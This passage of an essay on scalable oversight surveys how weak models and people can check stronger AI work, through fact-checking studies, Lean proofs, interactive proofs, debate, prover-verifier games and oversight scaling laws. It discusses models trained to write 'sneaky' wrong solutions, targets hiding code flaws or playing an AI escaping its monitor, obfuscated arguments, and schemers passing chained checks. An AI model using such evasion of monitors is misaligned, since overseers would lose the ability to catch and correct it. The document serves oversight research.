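On the 280 difficult sentences, people without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, and no other group improved significantly. This group did not see the checker's verdict. When that verdict was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, people scored 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw the quotations, the reasoning and the verdict scored up to 86%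 when the checker was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

This makes sense if the checker was better at finding evidence than at drawing conclusions from it. Its verdicts on these sentences were right only 60.5% of the time, but a good quotation can be useful even when the checker's verdict is wrong. Combining the votes of people who saw quotations with the checker's confident ratings raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

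Practice may account for part of that last gain, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the accuracy of individual people without help was 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and seeing the checker's full opinion made people significantly less accurate. Experienced overseers therefore benefit less from assistance and are more likely to be harmed by seeing a checker's opinion. The engineer is experienced in some parts of the grid report and a beginner in others, so she might reasonably want different help with each.

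Recchia and colleagues also gave people leads instead of conclusions, in the form of a list of research questions, but the list did not help. Unlike in the other experiment, their participants had already read GPT-4's answer, and most of the leads were poor. Together, the two experiments suggest that leads help when they are good and people have not already seen a verdict, but neither experiment tests these two conditions separately.

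An overseer can rarely avoid verdicts completely, because the report she is checking already claims to be sound, but she can avoid adding one from the assistant. The assistant could tell the engineer that the peak load on page 47 differs from the grid's own measurements, without saying whether it thinks the difference matters. She could also write down her own view of a section before she opens the assistant's comments. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this, and earlier research on AI advice gives some reason to expect it to work.

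An assistant that shows people only quotations still has to be trusted, because it can mislead them by choosing the quotations selectively. A trusted model has an advantage over a stronger untrusted one because, if its overseers have judged its abilities correctly, it can't choose quotations cleverly enough to deceive them, though it may still choose badly.

### When the assistant is much weaker

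Very little of this evidence concerns an assistant that is weaker than both the person and the system under review.

| Study | Assistant | Compared with the system checked | Compared with the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | CriticGPT | Started from the same model | Caught more planted bugs |
| Jain and colleagues | AI checker with web search | A separate model, trained to check facts | Better overall, worse on the 280 difficult sentences |
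| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | The same model | Better on most tasks |
| Recchia and colleagues | GPT-4 | The same model | Much better than their first guesses |
| Shi and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash | The same model | About equally accurate |

Jain and colleagues' difficult sentences come closest to testing help from a weak model, since the assistant was less accurate on them than the people it helped. But it was a capable model given questions that were hard for it, and it could still search well and pick out useful quotations. A generally weak model may be bad at those tasks too.

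There is some reason for optimism when the overseer is better at the task than her weak assistant. Recchia and colleagues summarise a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 earlier experiments. People and AI together typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, but did better than either alone when the people were better. Shi and colleagues' results also match the earlier calculation, in which the less accurate checker was more useful. Unassisted people were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions.

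Specialised training could make up for some of a weaker assistant's limitations. McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes and found that the smaller ones missed more planted bugs. But they roughly extrapolated that training a model to criticise code helped as much as using about 30 times more computing power in its initial training. These results come from critics working alone, so they do not show how much a small critic would help a person.

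The tasks are also very different from the engineer's. Most participants were not experts, most questions were short, and the experimenters knew the answers. The contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT tried to find ones a critic would miss, but no strong AI author chose its errors to exploit the weaknesses of a particular assistant and reader.

It is also unknown whether people would over-rely on a much weaker assistant. Its obvious mistakes might teach them to be careful, or to ignore it. In the earlier example of a report with 20 false claims among 1,000, an assistant that flags 25% of the false claims and 15% of the true ones would produce 152 flags, 5 of them correct. If the engineer has time to check 110 flags and still confirms 70% of the correct ones she reads, she catches 2 or 3 false claims, about one more than by checking at random. But 97% of the flags are false alarms, so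 she may well start to skim them. If she then confirms only 40% of the correct flags she reads, she catches 1 or 2 false claims, about as many as she would by checking carefully at random.

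## What a weak checker can establish about stronger work

The weak assistant in that example had to judge each claim by its own poor understanding. Some checks need almost no understanding. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 13,717,421 takes a while, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 3,607 and 3,803 do, even if the answer came from a brilliant mathematician with bad intentions. If everything in the grid report could be checked this easily, the engineer could manage with a very weak assistant. Alignment researchers have argued for years about how much advanced work can be checked this way.

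### The dispute over checking and producing

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that AI could produce most alignment research while people concentrated on evaluating it, because evaluation is generally easier than generation. Most computer scientists believe this holds for the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Leike also noted that spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds the examples of sudoku puzzles and websites, which take far longer to solve or build than to check.

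Leike's most relevant example is peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, so 77% agreement scores only about 0.39 on the κ formula for overlap between models. The committees could also agree because they missed the same flaw.

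John Wentworth, who wrote the Godzilla essay, replied in 2022 that the optimists were generalising from problems whose solutions are easy to check, where checking is of course easier than solving. His counterexample was the task of writing a program that eventually stops. This is easy to do, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it stops.

The usual answer is that an overseer doesn't have to accept every program. If the engineer asks for a program that stops and gets one she can't follow, she can ask for a simpler one. She can also ask an AI system to look for flaws, since a flaw is usually easy to confirm once it has been pointed out. Wentworth objected that people would rarely notice when this kind of checking fails, so having seen few failures is little evidence that it works. His opponents suggested looking at software security, where an attacker can eventually expose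 a missed flaw by breaking in.

The two sides are partly talking about different tasks, since the optimists mean confirming a reported flaw and Wentworth means ruling out flaws altogether. To rule them out, a checker has to search every place where an author could have hidden one. Leike accepted that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. He gave the example of a malicious AI that plants a weakness in a model by controlling the random numbers used to train it, which a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss.

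In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth wrote that if checking were easy, delegation would be "fundamentally viable in some deep, general sense". But people buy badly designed chairs and useless nutritional supplements (the second example is Leike's) because they can't judge what matters about them. A general claim that checking is easy or hard therefore settles little. The overseer needs whoever produced the work to supply evidence that a weak checker can assess, and she has to be willing to reject work that comes without it, including some good work.

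### A checker with almost no ability

Formal proof comes closest to this ideal. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. However long or strange a proof is, a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe this as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. The kernel can't find a proof, explain one or form a plan, so an overseer has no reason to worry that it is scheming. Its weakness is no drawback for this one job.

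On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. The very large gap in ability between author and checker did not affect the verdict.

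The certification involved more than running the code once. Eight days before the proof appeared, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published a guide to claims of this kind, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which warns readers to run some tests before relying on Lean code written by AI. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists the guide's four questions: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

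Computers could do most of the work on the last three. All 175,187 files compile, and a comparison tool confirmed that the code proves the intended statement. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, one in 28 minutes. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The testers also ran the checks on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

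These precautions are sensible because Lean has had bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that the security company found with help from GPT-5.6. When one character was requested from an extremely distant position in a text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole text. These results contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, so the company was able to produce a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault. The fake proof relied on an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, and Lean shows this axiom when a user checks which axioms the proof uses. The Riemann proof uses only the three standard axioms.

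### What people still have to check

A proof checker's kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. A theorem that the grid stays stable whenever demand is negative could have a flawless proof, but it would be useless because it doesn't cover positive demand. So the overseer has to read the statement and every definition it uses.

For the Riemann hypothesis this was fairly easy. The statement takes one line, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit the argument. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT also tested whether the proof could be used to derive statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good test because a subtly wrong definition would probably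 break the equivalence.

*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay that presents formal proof as a kind of scalable oversight, argues that checking a translation into Lean takes far less work than checking a proof. Anthropic relied heavily on this division of labour when it had Claude formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. Its staff wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, proved them and checked one another's work. Such circular checking does little harm here, though an overseer should distrust it elsewhere. A wrong intermediate statement can stop the proof from working, but it can't make Lean's kernel accept a false conclusion.

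Readers can also assume that a certificate proves more than it does. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, in a passage of his guide quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, and the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a hurried reader could easily assume it did.

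Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found a different mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore seems to hold, but the Lean check does not verify the proof in the paper, which is the one people would read.

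A correct theorem can also be weaker than the one announced. OpenAI said it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of a prize problem in physics. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that the Lean code establishes. Lean's proof-checking kernel cannot settle this dispute, which is about what the problem requires.

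A certificate doesn't give anyone understanding, either. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the Riemann proof extremely likely to be correct but said that no human understands it yet. A certificate is enough for an overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but the engineer needs more. She could ask for a formal proof that the new control software keeps the voltage within limits, but the proof would concern a mathematical model of the grid, and somebody would have to judge whether the real grid behaves like the model. Specifying exactly what the software should do might also take as much work as writing it. A weak assistant could help her compare the formal requirements with the English ones, and she could check most of its comments herself.

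### Questioning a prover nobody trusts

A formal proof requires the author to write out every step, but a checker can sometimes learn as much from far less if it asks questions the author can't predict.

Suppose the report depends on the product of two tables of whole numbers, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Recalculating it in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. A simple program can instead run a check that takes about 300 million. It picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the second table and then by the first, and compares the result with the claimed product times the same column. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time, so its chance of passing twenty checks, each with a new random column, is less than one in a million.

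In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with modest computing power exchanges messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power. For example, suppose the prover has to add up f(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 9, but the prover claims 10.

1. The verifier asks for the subtotal as a formula in x alone. The honest answer is 5x + 2, which gives 2 + 7 = 9. To support the claim of 10, the prover has to send something else, such as 6x + 2.
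2. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random x will almost certainly expose a difference. The verifier picks x = 7. The prover is now committed to a subtotal of 44, and the true one is 37.
3. The verifier asks for a formula in y with x fixed at 7. The honest answer is 23y + 7. To reach 44, the prover sends 16y + 14.
4. The verifier picks y = 4, which commits the prover to f(7, 4) = 78. The verifier works out f(7, 4) itself, gets 99 and rejects the claim.

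With two variables this saves no work. With 100 variables the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, too many for any computer to add one by one, but the verifier still asks only 100 questions and works out f once. If no variable appears with a power above 3, and the verifier picks each random number from 10¹⁸ possibilities, a false claim survives with probability at most 300 / 10¹⁸. (The real method uses remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers manageable.)

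In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that interactive proofs work for exactly the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists write this as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE includes problems that most of them think have no short written proofs, such as whether the first player can force a win from a given position in a game of Hex on a very large board.

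This is about as much as a weak verifier could establish, but the requirements are demanding. The question must have an exact mathematical form. The verifier must make random choices that the prover can't predict, and do its own arithmetic correctly. Even an honest prover may need an impossible amount of computing power to answer, in which case the verifier still accepts no false claim, but a true claim goes unproved. Much of the grid report fails the first requirement, because claims such as "the simulations covered the conditions that matter" are not mathematical statements.

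### Tests, reruns and judgement

Code is easier to check than most things because people can run it. If a program passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, an engineer can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand inputs of the same kind. This is useful evidence about accidental bugs, but much weaker evidence that the author hasn't hidden a failure on purpose. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. Running a million tests a second for a year would cover fewer than two in every million of them, so the tests would almost certainly miss a failure triggered by a single pair of numbers. A formal proof covers every input, so it is much stronger evidence than tests when one is available.

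A weak assistant can write tests from a list of requirements even if it can't write the program, so it can use testing to check stronger work. But the tests cover only what somebody thought to require. Leike also points out that if people suspect code contains something harmful, they can't just run it to find out. They have to review it first, and he thought it might then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find a hidden flaw.

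A weaker model can catch misreported results by rerunning a stronger model's simulations, but rerunning them won't expose a faulty assumption built into the simulations. For example, if simulations of a power grid assume that storms bring down only one line at a time, every rerun will contain the same error.

The report's main recommendation is even harder to check. Whether the region should adopt the new software depends on how demand will grow, how operators will behave and which risks are worth taking, and nobody can test the choice over twenty years before making it. Leike discusses a similar case, in which an AI predicts that a drug is safe but can't explain why. Clinical trials would catch quick side effects but miss very slow ones, so people would have no good way to check the prediction. The same difficulty arises when AI does alignment research. *Video and transcript of talk on automating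 alignment* treats evaluation as a central obstacle to this work, and notes that some parts are easier to evaluate than others.

A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier post by Leike, objected that choosing whatever looks promising to a human reviewer also rewards whatever fools the reviewer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that among 1,000 possible plans, 10 are good, 50 have flaws the reviewer can't see, and the rest look bad. An author that picks at random from the plans the reviewer would approve will pick a flawed one five times in six. The reviewer could be right about 950 of the 1,000 plans and still be wrong about most of the ones she sees. A stronger author could also find more of the plans that only look good.

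A weak assistant can still check the citations, the arithmetic and many of the factual claims behind a recommendation. But a recommendation based only on true statements can be bad advice if it gives one of them too little weight.

### Debate between strong models

*Debate* is an attempt to get help with such questions from models that are too strong to trust. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which one wins. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed it in 2018, hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to attack, so that training two models to beat each other would lead them to tell the truth.

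Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One model writes a large change to a program, and another says that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second attacks one step of the trace, where the function calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the working system uses a different version. A person can then look up the version number and decide who is right without understanding the rest of the change.

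In theory, debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover, if both debaters play perfectly. Debate also has the advantage that its last question can be an informal one that a person answers, so the original question doesn't need an exact mathematical form.

Early experiments were encouraging in a narrow setting. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had strong models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. With debate, accuracy rose from 48% to 76% for judges that were weaker models and from 60% to 88% for human judges. However, these judges mostly lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story, whereas an overseer's judge usually lacks ability.

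Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, including mathematics, coding and logic. On every task, debate beat *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Debate also beat letting the weak judge answer alone when the judge was missing a text, but the results were mixed when the judge and the debaters had the same information. The engineer's situation is closer to the second case, because she has the whole report but can't follow parts of it.

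### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

Debate also has a theoretical weakness called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it had appeared in experiments with people. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard pieces, so that both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it.

Her example is a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test shows that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime. To defend this, it divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims must be false, but the honest debater has to choose one to attack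 and can't tell which are false. If it picks a true one, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten more, and the debate eventually ends on a claim small enough for the judge to check. The judge finds that claim correct, so the dishonest debater wins.

Leike answered that an assistant could explain the Miller–Rabin test to the judge, who could then accept its result as evidence. This works for prime numbers because the test can be explained. If a model were confident in its work but couldn't explain why, he would reject the work for lack of evidence, even though this would sometimes mean rejecting correct work. This is probably the right policy for a cautious overseer, but checking by debate could then exclude much of a strong model's correct work.

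### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, answers a question, and the other, the estimator, says how likely the answer is to be right. The prover then breaks the question into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this on that subclaim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. If the prover is right about the direction of the error, it earns a reward that grows with the size of the error.

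Suppose the dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is probably off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same at the next level, the estimator will be off by about one point. A prover that doesn't know where its own flaw is can therefore gain little reward, and the estimator only has to report its uncertainty honestly.

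The main theorem shows that over d rounds, an honest prover can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ measures how delicate its argument is. It also shows that against a good enough estimator, a prover that answers a share c of the questions correctly can earn at most c/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. Correct answers therefore earn more reward, and training should push the prover towards them.

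The part about honest provers assumes that the prover knows the answer to every subclaim it uses and that its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Without stability, a dishonest estimator could defeat a sound argument by doubting every part of it slightly.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. To overturn that majority, someone would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If they chose that quarter at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly fall, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A proof with 100 essential steps is much more fragile. A 1% doubt about each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen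 and colleagues suggest that future protocols could use Lean to check the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the parts that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This division would suit the grid report quite well.

The protection against a dishonest prover doesn't need these assumptions. If a true argument is unstable, the overseer loses a correct answer, but dishonest provers still do badly on average. Losing correct answers is better than accepting wrong ones, although the loss could be large if most good arguments are unstable.

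Other limits matter more for a weak assistant. Only the judge can be weak, because the estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover. An overseer would therefore have no more reason to trust the estimator than the prover. The computing power the estimator needs also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round, roughly as q × 2^(3q) for q subclaims, and going from three to ten multiplies that factor by about seven million. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but the proof's procedure for constructing one requires knowing the right answers, so only experiments can show whether ordinary training would find one.

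The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so we can expect a well-trained prover to usually answer correctly, but a judge who has watched one debate about a report can't be sure which side was right. The guarantee depends on the judge's own answers being sound, too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name systematic human errors as an open problem, along with the possibility that debaters hide information in the subclaims.

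An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which introduced an error into the main theorem. Three of the researchers found and fixed it. The July 2026 version also credits the proof assistant Lean with exposing one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

### Training models to write checkable answers

A developer can also train a strong model to produce work that weak checkers can follow. Ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce such work. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes one mathematician as saying that "the paper is not written for humans", about the 166-page manuscript that OpenAI's AI wrote on the Navier–Stokes problem.

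Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied this on a small scale in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder to check. So they trained it in a game with a much smaller model, the verifier. In some rounds the large model was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in others, its "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier learned from both kinds of solution and became harder to fool over time.

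People with little time to check also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only the small model as a judge. This suggests that a trusted model could stand in for a human reader while a stronger model learns to write clearly. But the helpful model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers, and people became worse at catching the sneaky solutions. The same training can produce a model that explains itself clearly or one that is better at misleading people, so a developer has to be sure which one it is using.

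Some answers can come with a proof that a weaker checker can verify. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, by Noga Amit and colleagues (2024), trained a model to find the largest number that divides two others and to supply extra numbers that let a simple program confirm the answer. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the extra numbers are −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The checker needs only multiplication, addition and division. *Neural Interactive Proofs*, by Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day (2025), took the idea closer to practical oversight, with a trusted but limited verifier that learns to query one or more powerful provers. The experiments included a code-checking task with language models.

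All three projects used problems with definite answers, so the experimenters could tell helpful solutions from misleading ones and reward the right behaviour. A developer training a model to advise on how a grid will cope over the next twenty years would have to rely on reviewers' opinions of which answers were good, and the model might learn only to write advice they find easy to agree with.

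## How oversight weakens as the capability gap grows

Lean's kernel checks a brilliant author's proof as reliably as a beginner's. But most of the engineer's other checks depend on judgement, and a weak model's judgement presumably gets less reliable as the gap in ability between it and the author grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly this happens. They had language models play games in which one model, the guard, tries to catch or stop another, the target, and looked at how the results changed with the general ability of the two models.

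### Rating guards and targets

The measurements use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Players gain points when they win and lose points when they lose, and only the difference between two ratings means anything. If the guard's rating is E_G and the target's is E_H (H stands for Houdini, the study's name for the target), the guard should win with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

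A guard with the same rating as the target wins half the time. A guard 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, one 400 points behind about 9%, and one 800 points behind about 1%.

Each model has two ratings in each game, one as guard and one as target, because a good liar may be bad at catching liars. Engels and colleagues calculated these ratings from games between the models. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see replies from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. These ratings ranged from 1103 for a small Llama model to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o.

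Engels and colleagues then assumed a simple link between general ability, g, and skill at a game. Below some level g₁ a model can't really play, like a toddler at a chessboard, and small improvements make no difference. Above some higher level g₂ there is nothing left to gain, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Between the two levels,

skill = starting skill + α × (g − g₁),

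so each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill. They tried this out on a counting game in which players take turns to add between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The ratings showed all three stretches, with some stray results among the weaker models.

The slope α can differ between guards and targets. If it is steeper for guards, progress in AI should favour oversight, provided that overseers can keep using newer guards. An overseer who relies on inability can't do this, because her guard has to stay below the trust threshold while the targets improve. The targets' slope therefore matters most to her.

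### Four games

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out which other player is the killer. The villagers are guards and the killer is the target, so the game tests whether models can catch a liar in conversation. Stronger models were better in both roles, but general ability helped the villagers more, possibly because a better guard model improves five players and a better target model improves only one.

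In the debate game, the judge is the guard and the two debaters are the target. On questions that invite common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no more successful against them. The debaters' result is expected, because a more persuasive model also argues the true side more persuasively. On one of the three other question sets, neither role improved much with general ability.

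In the code game, the target tries to hide a flaw in a program and the guard inspects the program. Here general ability helped targets much more than guards. Stronger targets produced working flaws more often, but those flaws were no more likely to escape the guard's notice. The guards started with a large advantage, and even the strongest targets won barely more than half their games against the weakest guards.

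In the wargame, the target plays a fictional company's AI, which tries to gain trust and escape, and the guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates the events and, after five simulated months, decides whether the AI escaped. Stronger guards did better, but stronger targets did about the same as weak ones. Engels and colleagues suggest this may be because all the models used similar strategies.

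| Game | Effect of general ability on guards | Effect on targets | Success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Helps | Almost none | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Helps a lot | Helps | 13.5% |
| Code inspection | Helps slightly | Helps a lot | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Helps | Almost none | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. The scores in the other games are far lower, but a guard that acts at random in those games almost never wins. In theory, debate should do much better than this, though the theory assumes perfect play by the debaters and more elaborate rules.

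A gap of 400 points means that Chatbot Arena's users would prefer the stronger model's reply about 91% of the time. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so the figures in the table extend the fitted lines beyond the gaps Engels and colleagues observed. Gaps of 400 points probably exist now. The highest rating on an undated list from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is 1506, which is 403 points above the small Llama model's old rating, although ratings from different dates may not be comparable. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a shorter account by the same team, adds that success falls quickly towards zero at a gap of around 1,000 points. Debate should be an exception, because a judge who guesses will still sometimes be right.

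The percentages are also generous in one respect. The overseer may put other models between the weak guard and the strong target, and the table assumes that she uses the number of steps that gives the best chance of success.

### Checking in a chain

In chained oversight, which Engels and colleagues call *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger model. If that model passes, it helps to check a still stronger one. This is essentially the chain of ever stronger policemen from the discussion of Wentworth's essay. Every check must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each check.

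Suppose the final target is 400 points above the trusted guard in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If the game favours guards enough to offset this gap, the guard and the target are equally skilled at it, and a single check succeeds 50% of the time.

Adding an intermediate model, 200 points above the guard in general ability, splits the check into two. The intermediate model is 200 points less skilled as a target than the final target, so the guard catches it about 76% of the time. It is also 200 points more skilled as a guard than the original guard, so it has about a 76% chance of catching the final target. Both checks succeed with probability 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%, which is better than with the single check.

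The result is different if the final target is also 400 points ahead in the game. A single check succeeds only about 9% of the time. With the intermediate model, the guard at each link is 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. The chain then succeeds with probability 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%, so the extra link lowers the chance of success.

| Number of steps | Guard and target equally skilled | Target 400 points ahead in the game |
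|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |
| 10 | 31% | 0.03% |

The columns differ because a guard facing a target of its own general ability would be 400 points ahead in the left-hand column and have no advantage in the right-hand column. Smaller steps narrow the gap in general ability between the two models at each link, but at most they can close it. If the guard has no advantage at equal ability, the chance that each link holds only approaches 50% as the steps shrink, and ten such links rarely all hold. For a link to hold 99% of the time, the guard needs an advantage of about 800 points at equal ability, however small the steps are.

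This partly answers the question of how large the gap between links can safely be, which the policeman argument left open. Wentworth's worry that a hundred links give a hundred chances to break is justified unless checking is much easier than evading. Even when the game is extremely hard for targets, the best number of steps for a 400-point gap is only about 2.3, according to the formula that Engels and colleagues derive for equal slopes of 1. An overseer would therefore do better to give the guard an advantage than to add links. Direct access to logs gives the engineer's assistant such an advantage, as does requiring the author to supply a formal proof.

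The best number of steps also depends on whether guards or targets gain more from general ability. In Mafia, debate and the wargame, guards gain more, so the best number of steps never falls as the gap grows, because the later guards in the chain gain more than the targets they face. In the code game, a single check is best at small gaps and two steps are best over a middle range. At larger gaps a single check is best again, because targets gain more from general ability than guards do.

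### What the later links rest on

The engineer can trust the first model in the chain because it is too weak to scheme. That reason doesn't apply to the model in the middle, which she would have rejected if she had tested it against her threshold. She trusts it only because it passed a check.

Suppose that 10 in every 100 models like the middle one scheme, and that the check catches 76% of schemers and never rejects an honest model. Then 2 or 3 of the 10 schemers pass, along with the 90 honest models, so about 2.6% of the models that pass are schemers. If the check catches only 24% of schemers, 7.8% of the models that pass are schemers. The engineer in the earlier grid software example could accept a probability of at most 1%, so neither check would be good enough.

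If a schemer passes, it becomes the guard at the next link and may approve the final target whatever that target has done. Multiplying the probabilities counts this as a failure of the whole chain, but the engineer wouldn't see the failure because every link would appear to have held. The multiplication also requires knowing each later link's chance of holding given that the earlier ones held. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real links may depend on one another in ways that make errors larger or smaller. If the trusted model can't recognise a flaw, its successor may well be unable to either, particularly if the two learned from similar data.

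Overseers would also have to repeat this for each new generation of models. If a chain succeeds with probability s each time, the chance that all k generations pass safely is s^k. If s is 90%, that chance falls below half after seven generations. Engels and colleagues contrast their success rates with the limits people accept for other technologies, such as fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight in the United States.

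### Training a strong model on weak labels

The weak model is an inspector in the games, but it could instead be a teacher. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a developer trains a strong model on answers, or labels, from a weak model and hopes that the student will do better than its teacher. If this works well enough, the engineer could have an assistant that learned to assess reports from a trusted model's labels but is much more capable than any model below the trust threshold.

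Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard test while at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained a large model on those labels, and trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

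PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score the student could reach − teacher's score).

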